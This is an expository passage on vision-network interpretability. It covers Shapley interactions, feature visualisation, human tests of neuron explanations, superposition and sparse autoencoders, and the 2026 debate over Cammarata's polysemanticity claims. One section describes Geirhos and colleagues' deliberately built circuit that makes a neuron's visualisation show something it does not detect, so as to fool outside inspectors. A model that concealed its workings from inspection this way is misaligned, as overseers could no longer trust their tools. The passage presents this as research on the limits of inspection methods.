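Shapley values take interactions into account but don't show what they are. Suppose W stays on, and only L and Y share the credit. On the long yellow bus, either neuron is enough, so whichever is switched on first gets the credit. On the short bus with some yellow paint, both are necessary, so whichever is switched on last gets it. Averaged over the two orders, each neuron's share is ½ on both pictures, although the interaction is −1 for the long bus and +1 for the short one.

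Averaging interactions can also hide them. On the partly yellow bus, the interaction of L and Y is +1 with W on. With W off, nothing supports "car", so either L or Y is enough and their interaction is −1, which makes the average 0. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) raises this problem for interactions between parts of a network's input, and measures them separately according to how much of the remaining input is present.

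Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, calculated every interaction among the residual blocks of two ImageNet networks. ResNet-18 has eight blocks, so they ran 10,000 pictures through all 256 combinations of blocks on and off. For ResNet-34, with 16 blocks, they ran 1,000 pictures through 65,536 combinations. The interaction of a group of blocks is what remains of the group's joint effect after subtracting the effects of all the smaller groups inside it:

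Δ_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

where T runs over every subset of S, including S itself and the empty set. If the blocks' effects simply added up, only the terms for single blocks would remain. In fact, the squared interactions were largest in total for groups of five blocks in ResNet-18 and ten in ResNet-34.

That sounds as if the blocks work in large teams, but the formula itself favours large groups. It adds and subtracts 2^k results for a group of k blocks, so any irregularity in the results builds up. If v(T) were an unrelated random number for every combination of blocks, the expected share for groups of size k would be proportional to C(8, k) × 2^k. The comparison for ResNet-18 is uncomfortably close:

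| Size of group | Measured share of squared interactions | Expected from random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 blocks | 14.2% | 8.8% |
| 4 to 6 blocks | 71.6% | 71.7% |
| 7 or 8 blocks | 14.2% | 19.5% |

The blocks' effects are clearly not additive. But a network with half its blocks missing is in a state very different from any it was trained in, and its scores may be erratic enough to produce most of this pattern. So the peak at five is weak evidence that blocks work together in groups of five.

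Yan and colleagues have better evidence that the interactions vary with the picture. They described each picture by its 32 strongest interactions in ResNet-18 and then found the other picture most similar to it. This picture belonged to the same class 24.2% of the time, against 0.1% by chance. Some of the similarity probably arises because they tracked the score of the predicted class, and the network usually predicts the same class for two pictures of one class. When they used all 1,000 class scores, pictures of the same class still shared more interactions than pictures of different classes, but the difference was less than a third as large. Their method needs a measurement for every combination, so it can handle eight blocks but not the 512 neurons of a single layer.

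### A share is not a description

Even a complete list of shares and interactions would not show what the neurons detect. L and Y have equal shares on the long yellow bus, but the calculation does not show that one responds to length and the other to paint. For the class "dumbbell", Ghorbani and Zou show two filters with high Shapley values. They had to look at the pictures that activated each filter most to find out why it mattered. One filter responded to shapes like dumbbells. The other responded to people with visible arms, probably because photographs of dumbbells often show people holding them.

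## Can people tell what a neuron does from the images that excite it?

Most descriptions of neurons, like those of the two "dumbbell" filters, are based on pictures that researchers chose or made because they excite the neuron strongly. At best, such pictures show what excites the neuron. They don't show how its output affects the network's answer, though people often assume they do.

### Finding pictures and making them

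The simplest method, which Zeiler and Fergus used, is to look at the nine or so photographs that excite the neuron most. But each photograph contains many things. If all nine show dogs' faces, it is hard to tell whether the neuron responds to whole faces or only to eyes, because the two nearly always appear together.

Feature visualisation makes a new picture instead. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes every pixel a little in whichever direction raises the neuron's activation:

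x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

where x is the picture, a is the activation and η sets the size of the step. *Feature Visualization* (2017), whose lead author, Chris Olah, later traced the curve and dog-head circuits, argues that this separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it. If only the eyes matter, nothing in the procedure would add the rest of the face.

Adjusting an image only to excite the neuron mostly produces fine-grained noise that looks like nothing in particular. Researchers therefore blur the image between steps, shift and rotate it slightly to favour patterns that still excite the neuron after small movements, or use a second model trained on photographs to make the image more realistic. Stronger constraints give more natural images, but they make it harder to know how much of the image came from the neuron.

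### What the strongest responses leave out

Both methods look only at the top of the neuron's range. Take two invented neurons:

| Neuron | Wheels | Clock faces | Plates | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

For each of the two neurons, the nine photographs that excite it most all show wheels, and feature visualisation would also produce a wheel. But if the collection has 1,000 pictures of wheels and 20,000 of clocks, Q sends later layers twelve times as much signal in total in response to clocks as to wheels.

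Inhibition is just as hard to see. Wheels at the top of an image inhibit InceptionV1's car detector, so a synthetic image made to excite it would have none there. But the image would also lack unrelated objects, such as giraffes, and a viewer couldn't tell which absence matters. Looking at the photographs that excite the neuron least helps only if the experimenter uses the neuron's value before the rectifier, because after it an upside-down car and a blank wall both give zero.

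Both kinds of picture also omit any information about later layers, so the two identical wheel detectors would have identical pictures despite their opposite effects on the car score.

### Testing whether the pictures help

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people can use example pictures to predict what excites neurons in the middle of a network. They showed each participant pictures that excited a neuron in InceptionV1 very strongly and pictures that excited it very weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would excite it more. When the examples were synthetic, participants were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the examples were photographs, they were right 92% of the time and answered nearly four seconds faster. Experts did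 no better than lay people.

This test was arguably unfair to synthetic pictures. They are supposed to help people tell whether a neuron responds to a dog's eyes or its face, but someone can tell a photograph of a dog from one of a lorry without knowing which part of the dog matters. Comments like this led Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues to design a second experiment around changes to a single photograph, reported in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021).

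The researchers made two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a neuron and covered part of each with a 90-by-90-pixel square. They placed one square where it lowered the neuron's activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the neuron more, by working out what the reference pictures had in common and judging which copy showed more of it. The instructions didn't mention neurons and described the right answer as the picture that a machine "favoured" more.

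The experimenters recruited 323 people online, excluded those who failed checks on attention and effort, and kept 50 in each of five conditions. Each person saw one kind of reference picture and answered 18 real questions, plus three obvious ones as a check. The two lead authors also did the task in every condition, to estimate how well someone who fully understood it could do.

| Reference pictures | Online participants | The two experts |
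|---|---|---|
| Nine synthetic pictures | 67% ± 4 | 69% ± 5 |
| Nine photographs | 67% ± 3 | 73% ± 3 |
| Five photographs and four synthetic pictures | 67% ± 3 | 68% ± 4 |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% ± 3 | 70% ± 4 |
| None | 60% ± 3 | 62% ± 3 |

Synthetic pictures helped a little, but no more than ordinary photographs did. People scored 60% without references because the covered photographs contain clues. A rule that always chose the copy where the square hid the plainer patch, such as blue sky, scored 63%, as did a rule that always chose the copy showing more of the main object. People with reference pictures scored about four points higher than these rules, which ignore the neuron.

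Accuracy varied widely between neurons. Participants did well on one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but were close to chance on many others. They also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a square of fixed size can't cover exactly the part that matters, so a fairer test of fine distinctions might use other shapes. Still, participants only had to choose between two places, and even the people who designed the task were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

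Even a perfect score would have shown only that participants could tell what excites the neuron. A participant who knew exactly which patch of fur excited it still would not have known whether the neuron raises the network's score for "dog", lowers its score for "cat" or has no effect on either.

### Do larger or newer networks have clearer neurons?

Larger networks might be easier to interpret, since they have more neurons to share out among the things they detect. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using the task with two different photographs on 767 neurons from nine networks. The smallest network, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), had 6.8 million weights, and the largest had 89 million. Some had been trained on about a million pictures and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people took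 part.

With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. They did no better on larger networks or on those trained with more data, and they did slightly worse on the most recent designs than on GoogLeNet. For every network, people did better with photographs than with synthetic pictures.

The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks by asking people to choose between less extreme pictures, with the same references as before. When the more exciting picture came from the 99th percentile, where only one picture in a hundred excites the neuron more, accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with synthetic pictures. This is the best evidence that the missing middle of the range matters in practice, because it shows that people who seemed to understand a neuron had mostly learned to recognise the pictures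 that excite it most.

The researchers checked whether the harder pictures formed a separate group, and found that activations tapered off smoothly from a single peak. They took this as a sign that the same features excited the neuron across the whole range. That doesn't follow, because a neuron like Q could respond most strongly to wheels and moderately to clocks and still have a smooth range of activations. Whether or not the features were the same, the top nine pictures were a poor guide to the rest.

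Scores on this task are hard to compare between networks because the task also shows pictures that excite the neuron least, and people can find the right answer by ruling out the wrong one. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the most exciting reference pictures with ones from the middle of the neuron's range, which should have left people guessing. People still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Subtracting these baselines from the 2023 experiment's scores of 83% and 80% leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, and Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses.

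The reversal depends on measuring improvement by subtraction. As a share of the possible improvement, ResNet-50 gained 23 of 40 points and the transformer 26.4 of 46.4, or about 57% each. So the two networks may be equally hard to interpret. Small differences between networks on this task mean little, but the finding that size brought no clear benefit still holds.

Colin and colleagues also tried a task that people can't solve by ruling out a wrong answer, in which they click on the part of a new picture where they expect a feature to respond. The features were extracted from vision transformers with sparse autoencoders, so the scores don't carry over to neurons in convolutional networks. Even so, people felt most confident when describing features from DINOv2, which had the lowest score of the six models on the clicking task, so a picture can look clear and still mislead.

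### Replacing the people with a program

Human tests are expensive. Covering all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, had a program do the task instead. For each of the two pictures, it calculates how much more the picture resembles the most exciting references than the least exciting ones. The estimated chance of a right answer is

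p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where Δ₊ and Δ₋ are those differences for the right and the wrong picture, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α is a constant that the researchers set using a small sample of human results. A neuron's score is the average of p over 20 pairs.

Across the neurons from the 2023 experiment, the program's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that noise in the human results would allow. In a harder test, the researchers had the program pick out the clearest and least clear neurons among those nobody had yet tested. 236 new participants then did well on the neurons it had picked as clearest and badly on the others.

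They then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. GoogLeNet scored highest, and more accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of between −0.5 and −0.6. When a single ResNet-50 was trained, its average score jumped in the first pass through the pictures, then also declined as accuracy rose. This may be because detectors for simple things like colours gave way to more complicated ones.

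There is not enough evidence to conclude that more accurate networks have less clear neurons. The program uses the least exciting references too, so it can also succeed by elimination. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which uses different automated measures, reports that smaller, less accurate convolutional networks are usually harder to interpret.

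### A feather neuron that shows a doughnut

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks that violate the assumption, made in the experiments so far, that a synthetic picture at least shows something the neuron responds to in normal use.

They started with two neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, F for feathers and D for doughnuts, and added a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a picture produced by feature visualisation. Telling them apart is easy, and E was right 99.49% of the time. Two more neurons, B and C, use E as a switch, and a final neuron, A, adds them up. With 100 as the large constant that works the switch and invented activations, the arithmetic is:

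| Input | E | D | F | B = max(0, D − 100E) | C = max(0, F − 100(1 − E)) | A = B + C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise on its way to becoming a picture | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

On photographs, neuron A responds to feathers and ignores doughnuts. During feature visualisation, only the signal from the doughnut neuron, D, reaches A, so each step makes the picture more like a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues applied this circuit to the whole last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a slightly different circuit, they could make a neuron's picture show the Mona Lisa. A second method gave 512 neurons in a ResNet-50 nearly identical pictures without changing the network's accuracy.

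Someone has to build such a circuit on purpose, so the result matters most to an outside inspector who relies on these pictures to check a company's network. For ordinary networks, Geirhos and colleagues used a different test. If a synthetic picture for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should excite roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity in each layer of an unaltered InceptionV1, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. It was close to 0 for the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

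They conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. Some mismatch is expected because synthetic pictures have odd colours and textures and lack ordinary backgrounds, but this explanation is less convincing in the middle layers, where neurons respond to parts of objects. A more serious limitation is that the check covers only pictures made for the last layer, where the right class is known. A picture made for a curve detector passes through far fewer layers and might do better on the same check.

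Their theoretical result concerns what anyone could infer from a neuron's extremes. Suppose we know the picture that excites a neuron most, the one that excites it least, and the activation for each, f_max and f_min. Guessing the midpoint for every other picture gives an error of at most

(f_max − f_min) / 2

Geirhos and colleagues prove that no other method of using the two pictures can guarantee a smaller error. For any neuron, there is another possible neuron with the same two extremes on which the other method's error is at least as large. The extremes also can't guarantee a correct answer about whether a new picture's activation is closer to the neuron's maximum or minimum. Knowing that the neuron belongs to a trained neural network doesn't help. The extremes are enough for a straight-line function of a single input, since two points fix a line, but a picture has thousands of inputs.

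The proof is about what the pictures can guarantee, and it allows for neurons that may not exist in any real network. In practice the pictures do carry information, since Borowski and colleagues' participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic ones. But the proof does mean that the pictures can't be trusted without checking them against others.

### Pictures as hypotheses

People who use feature visualisation can accept most of this, because the better work never treated the pictures as proof. The 2017 article gives an example. The synthetic picture for one neuron in InceptionV1 had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then generated several pictures at once, with an extra term in the calculation that rewarded them for being different from one another. Some had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so fur seemed a better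 guess. Photographs that excited the neuron broadly confirmed it, and they included a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. (Another neuron's pictures showed cats, foxes and cars, which no single guess covers.)

On this view, a picture is an easy way to get an idea, and later tests provide the evidence. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using feature visualisation to explore and other methods to confirm. This is a good reply, but accepting it means giving up the claim that made synthetic pictures special. If photographs are needed to establish what the neuron detects, and people predict activations at least as well from photographs alone, synthetic pictures are useful mainly for suggesting possibilities that the photographs don't.

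Better-looking pictures won't settle the question either. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) introduces a new way to generate them. Four people and two AI models, who didn't know which method had made which pictures, rated the idea shared by its pictures as clearer than for two rival methods. But the raters didn't have to predict anything, and DINOv2 shows that a feeling of clarity can be poor evidence of understanding.

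A hypothesis about how the neuron affects the network's answer needs a different kind of test. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) points out that switching neurons off can identify the ones a network relies on without checking whether anyone has described them correctly. Conversely, photographs can confirm that the fur neuron responds to fur and to the spoon, but they can't show whether it helps the network recognise dogs or causes it to misclassify the spoon. Finding that out would require changing the neuron's output and measuring how the class scores change.

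## Does one neuron stand for several unrelated things?

Some neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to several things that seem unrelated. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds strongly to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. It is labelled 4e:55, for channel 55 in layer 4e, the seventh of the network's nine main blocks. Olah and colleagues made it their standard example in 2020. Synthetic pictures for this neuron showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and the researchers saw no subtle feature that they all shared. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the same explanation, that two unrelated features happened to end up in one neuron.

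In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata took back the example he had helped make famous. The dispute matters for measuring a neuron's contribution because switching off a neuron with two unrelated functions disrupts both.

### Three features in two neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one possible explanation for it. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, some neurons must help represent more than one feature. But a layer with as many neurons as features could also have polysemantic neurons if each feature were spread over several of them.

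Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks and found that superposition can arise by itself. An invented case shows how it works. Suppose a layer has two neurons but three features to pass on. Each feature produces its own pair of activations:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | 1 | 0 |
| Car front | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Bridge | −0.5 | −0.87 |

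The three pairs, drawn as arrows from one point, are 120 degrees apart. To read off a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's own pair and adds the results. If the picture shows only a cat, the reading for "cat's face" is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The reading for "car front" is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the reading for "bridge" is also −0.5. These −0.5 readings are interference, and they equal the cosine of the 120-degree angle between the arrows. A rectifier turns both into 0, so the next layer reads all three features correctly from only two neurons.

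Features interfere with each other when they occur together. A cat next to a car gives activations of 0.5 and 0.87, so the reading for each of the two features is 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are present, the activations cancel to zero and the next layer receives no signal.

Whether that is tolerable depends on how often it happens. If each feature appears in one picture in 100, independently of the others, 99% of the pictures that contain any of them contain only one. We can compare this arrangement with a simpler one, in which cats and cars have a neuron each and the network ignores bridges. The error is the squared difference between each reading and the true value, added up over the three features:

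| How often each feature appears | Average error, three features sharing two neurons | Average error, bridges ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 picture in 100 | 0.00015 | 0.01 |
| 1 picture in 2 | 0.56 | 0.5 |

Sharing is about 66 times better for the rare features and slightly worse for the common ones. Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off in their trained networks, which stored more features as features became rarer.

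*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) describes two neurons that hold five features. If the features are drawn as evenly spaced arrows, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature adds cos 72°, or about 0.31, to each neighbour's reading. A rectifier removes only negative numbers, so the network must also subtract about 0.31 from every reading, which leaves 0.69 for the active feature.

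Unlike InceptionV1's rectified channels, the neurons in these toy layers can output negative numbers. But Elhage and colleagues also trained versions with rectified neurons, and some of those neurons became polysemantic too.

### What superposition would do to an ablation

In the example, an activation of −0.5 in neuron 1 could come from a car or a bridge, and only neuron 2 tells them apart. An activation of 0.5 could come from a faint cat or from a clear cat beside a car. Ablating neuron 1 has a different effect in almost every picture:

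| In the picture | Readings for cat, car, bridge | Readings with neuron 1 off |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Car | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| Cat and car | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| Car and bridge | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |

Neuron 1 carries the whole signal for a cat that appears alone and a quarter of the signal for a car that appears alone. When the car is beside a cat, the neuron makes the car harder to detect, but when the car is beside a bridge, its signal depends entirely on the neuron. Someone who looked at the strongest responses would call this a cat neuron, a label that fits the first row well but doesn't describe the last row at all.

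The grouping is also arbitrary. If we turned all three arrows by 30 degrees, every reading would stay the same, but neuron 1's activation would rise for cats, fall for cars and stay the same for bridges. If real layers work like this, we learn very little from a neuron responding to both cats and cars, because training could just as easily have paired cats with bridges.

### Untangling the neurons with a second network

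Researchers who accept superposition look for features in combinations of neurons. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of features, few of them active at once. It computes

f = max(0, Ea + b)

â = Df + c

where a is the layer's activations, f is the longer list and â is an attempt to rebuild a from that list. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce

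|a − â|² + λ Σ f_i

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises having many features active at once, and λ sets the balance between them. In the two-neuron example, an autoencoder with three entries could recover cats, cars and bridges as separate features.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied autoencoders to the network's early layers. Earlier work had identified ten neurons there that detect curves at different angles, with gaps between some of the angles. The autoencoders revealed more curve detectors at some of the missing angles and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features.

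The extra curve detectors are weaker evidence for superposition than they may seem. Ten detectors spread evenly around a circle would be 36 degrees apart. A curve halfway between two of them would partly excite both, and an autoencoder could give this joint response its own entry. The layer would then represent more angles than it has curve neurons, but it wouldn't be packing unrelated things together. Splitting polysemantic neurons is more direct evidence of such packing.

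An autoencoder can also produce features that the network doesn't have. Suppose cats and cars often appeared together in the two-neuron example, and the list had room for a fourth entry. One entry for "cat and car" adds λ to the penalty, while separate entries add 2λ. The combined feature would therefore have the lower penalty, even though the layer stored only cats, cars and bridges. To show that the network uses a feature from the list, an experimenter has to alter that feature and see whether the class scores change, as Melander and colleagues did in a vision transformer.

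### The V-shape explanation

Cammarata worked with Olah on the original study of circuits and now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks. His essay, published on 15 October 2026, has not been peer reviewed, and he calls it a working hypothesis.

By his account, he had already seen the grid of cat and car pictures for 4e:55 hundreds of times when he asked what single thing they might have in common. He decided it was a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point at the chin, and so does the front of a car from certain angles. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026), he told *MIT Technology Review* that he saw this in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model.

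The best evidence that neuron 4e:55 doesn't simply detect two unrelated things, cats and cars, is its response to pictures that contain neither. It also responds to the corner of a pool table, the nose of a bullet train, and V-shaped flames, which separate responses to cats and cars would not explain. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) adds that it doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

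Gao Yunyi (2026), in the Leiphone article *推翻一切！* ("Overturning Everything!"), describes why Cammarata thinks the older pictures misled people. ImageNet has so many cats and dogs that feature visualisation tends to add whiskers and fur to a shape that would activate the neuron without them. A researcher then sees the whiskers and concludes that the neuron detects animals. Cammarata's team changed the method to keep the synthetic picture closer to the activations that real photographs produce. They also looked at what lowers the neuron's value, and found round things such as balls, wheels and faces.

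The rectifier sets negative values to zero, so roundness can affect later layers only by cancelling some of the evidence for a V in the same patch.

It is easy to find a V once you are looking for one. Olah and colleagues' list included furry legs, and two legs do meet in an upside-down V, but so do the sides of a tent and the covers of an open book. A dobermann's head is roughly wedge-shaped, so whether it counts as an exception depends on the photograph. One solution is to have people mark the V shapes in a random set of photographs without knowing the activations, and then check how well their marks predict the neuron's response. Altered pictures would help as well:

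| Test picture | If the neuron detects any V | If it detects only cats and cars |
|---|---|---|
| A plain V on a blank background | strong response | weak |
| A V-shaped flame | strong | weak |
| A cat with a round face | weak | strong |
| A car with a rounded front | weak | strong |

The flames, the pool table and the train are all evidence against the view in the right-hand column, at least in its pure form. The last two rows are a harder test of Cammarata's view.

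In Gao's October 16 account, the neuron doesn't recognise cats or cars at all. According to Head Topics, an October 30 revision to the essay says that it does still detect them, with the V shape as their shared feature. The revised claim is weaker, because a neuron can respond to cats and cars, and a little to other pointed things, without responding strongly to a plain V. Measuring its response to a plain V and to a cat on the same scale would show how much of the original claim is still true.

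### Cars among the dog neurons

Olah and colleagues' other well-known example was the circuit that spreads a car detector's signal over several dog neurons. They took it as a case of superposition, in which later layers could recover the car signal from the combination of dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. He also says that this was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that he knows of no other published since.

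Gao's new explanation is that the "dog" neurons detect pose. The team traced gradients through the circuit, removed connections, and concluded that these neurons respond to an object that faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. Dogs and cars often appear this way in photographs. The pose signal then feeds into separate circuits for recognising cars and dogs. Feature visualisation had produced dogs because the training pictures include so many of them, and because once an image starts to look like a dog, small changes rarely turn it into something else.

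In excerpts that Zvi Mowshowitz published in *I Can See Everything* (2026), Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred pose neurons of this kind, which nobody had noticed. He suggests describing a neuron without using groups of nouns, which would rule out "cats and cars".

This seems to me the more persuasive of his two reinterpretations.

This interpretation is based on removing connections, and it explains how a signal from a car detector can be useful in a neuron that dogs also excite. Olah and colleagues had already found neurons for dogs' heads facing left and right, so the idea that InceptionV1 represents pose isn't new.

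### Neurons that branch out

Some mixed neurons can't be explained by a single shape or pose. For these, Cammarata proposes *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron comes to respond during training to things related to those it already responds to, then to things related to the new ones, and so on. In Gao's example, a neuron starts with fields of yellow rapeseed flowers, extends to other yellow things, round things, and animals in flower fields, including dogs, and eventually responds to green broccoli, which looks unrelated to rapeseed unless you know the steps in between.

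Under superposition, training can put any two features in the same neuron if they rarely occur together, whereas under recursive generalisation, each new case resembles something the neuron already responds to. Cammarata says that he retrained InceptionV1 in its original form, tracked the neurons he found hardest to interpret, and saw them begin responding to reasonably related things.

Watching neurons during training matters because anyone can invent a chain of resemblances between two things afterwards. Broccoli can be linked to clock faces, for example, through tennis balls, which are greenish and round. If saved copies of the network show that a neuron started responding to yellow objects before broccoli, the order of those steps is an observation. It would still help to mix together the things that two randomly chosen neurons respond to, show them to people, and see how often they come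 up with an equally convincing chain.

When Bau and colleagues blended neurons at random, the blends matched far fewer concepts than the original neurons did. This gives some support to the idea that training tends to align concepts with individual neurons, but it doesn't show that a typical neuron has only one meaning.

### A more readable InceptionV1

Researchers had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of the image network InceptionV1, and Gao puts the old estimate at 5%. Cammarata attributes this to faults in the architecture, which he says made the later layers overflow, and to weak tools, which made the result look worse. He trained a version with improvements of the kind that designers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. He kept the size of the model and the training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are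 easily interpretable.

The best-known such improvement is the skip connection. InceptionV1 has none, so each block has to compute something new and also pass on everything that later blocks need. That could plausibly overload the later layers. Gao gives ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network with skip connections, as an example of an architecture in which more than 99% of last-layer neurons are readable.

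According to Gao, the team judged readability with the adjusted form of feature visualisation. Geirhos and colleagues had found that, in most of InceptionV1's layers, ordinary synthetic pictures excite quite different neurons from photographs, and the adjustment addresses this weakness. But it also makes the before-and-after comparison harder to interpret, because both the network and the tool have changed. Gao reports that the new tools made the original InceptionV1 much more readable too, so we can learn what the architecture contributed only by comparing the two networks under the same tools.

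"Easily interpretable" also means less than it seems to. In Zimmermann and colleagues' experiments, people predicted a neuron's most extreme responses well and its ordinary ones much less well. They did slightly worse on the most recent designs than on InceptionV1, whereas Gao reports that Cammarata thinks better models are easier to interpret. The two may be compatible, because Zimmermann and colleagues used neurons from throughout each network and older synthetic pictures. A good test would be to run their prediction task on the last layer of both versions of InceptionV1, using pictures that produce moderate responses as well as extreme ones.

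### Squeezing a layer

If superposition is a response to a shortage of neurons, networks with fewer neurons should show more of it. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and says they were readable at every size. Smaller networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had several neurons for particular kinds.

Gao describes a more extreme experiment on layer 3b of InceptionV1. The team cut the layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Signals can't bypass this layer, so all the information the network uses to recognise objects has to pass through those ten neurons. All ten were interpretable, and they responded to broader ranges of features than the original neurons did. One responded to curves and rings, replacing the ten original curve detectors, and two others responded to round shapes.

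This result is evidence against the idea that crowding produces arbitrary mixtures, but it isn't decisive. As the two-neuron example shows, sharing a neuron helps only if the features seldom occur together. Edges and textures are common in almost any part of a photograph, so an early layer may be a poor place to look for sharing. Ten neurons are also a small sample. A network that had lost most of its features would also lack arbitrary mixtures, so the result needs to be considered alongside the network's accuracy. For instance, if a neuron responds to curves at every angle, later layers can't use its output to determine which way a curve bends.

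The two explanations also predict different mistakes in a network that has too few neurons. Suppose two neurons have to cover saloon cars, vans and cats. If training groups similar things, one neuron covers vehicles and the other covers cats, so the network confuses saloons with vans but can still recognise a cat sitting on a van. With superposition, the network can tell all three apart when they appear alone, but it makes mistakes when the cat is on the van. Counting these mistakes in small networks would test the explanations without having to decide what a neuron means.

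Gao also reports that features from sparse autoencoders responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, and suggests that the autoencoders may have created these features rather than revealed them. This conflicts with Gorton's finding that sparse autoencoders can split polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. Both could be true of different autoencoders, because the length of the list and the size of the penalty affect how broad each feature is.

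### The replies

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic.

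This disagreement is partly about words. Cammarata accepts that his percentages depend on what counts as one thing, but says that why things share a neuron matters more. He has a point when the aim is to decide how to study a network, since a neuron with a traceable history is a better place to start than an arbitrary mixture. Nanda's stricter standard is more useful for measuring a neuron's contribution, because switching off the rapeseed neuron also removes its response to broccoli, even if the steps connecting the two are sensible.

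Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports two harsher replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of the most advanced models, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the state of the field.

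Potts's description fits the rereading of 4e:55 better than it fits the work on retrained networks, since other people can repeat those experiments. Hilton's objection is about today's largest models, so it could be right without affecting Cammarata's claims about InceptionV1. Cammarata told the magazine that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

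Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative end of a neuron's range) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Mowshowitz points out that this figure doesn't measure the same thing as the figure from a 2023 OpenAI project, which could interpret about 1.7% of neurons in an older model.

In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 10, 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied a language model and found that most of its neurons have either one function or one that matters far more than the others. They concentrate on strong activations, which have most of the effect on the model, and they acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. The paper supports the general idea, but it isn't an independent replication, since Cammarata is one of its authors, and it doesn't test the claims about InceptionV1.

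Researchers outside Goodfire have since reported something similar in language models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates neurons and what they add to the output, and found that a neuron very rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron, for example, responds to two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and the other about who wrote a Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John.

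A neuron can look polysemantic when we examine its inputs, yet have a single, simple effect on the output. Conversely, a neuron that detects only V shapes might have several effects, raising the scores for foxes, fireboats and sports cars. 4e:55 may have one meaning or several, depending on whether we look at its inputs or its effects on the output.

### A clean neuron can still hurt

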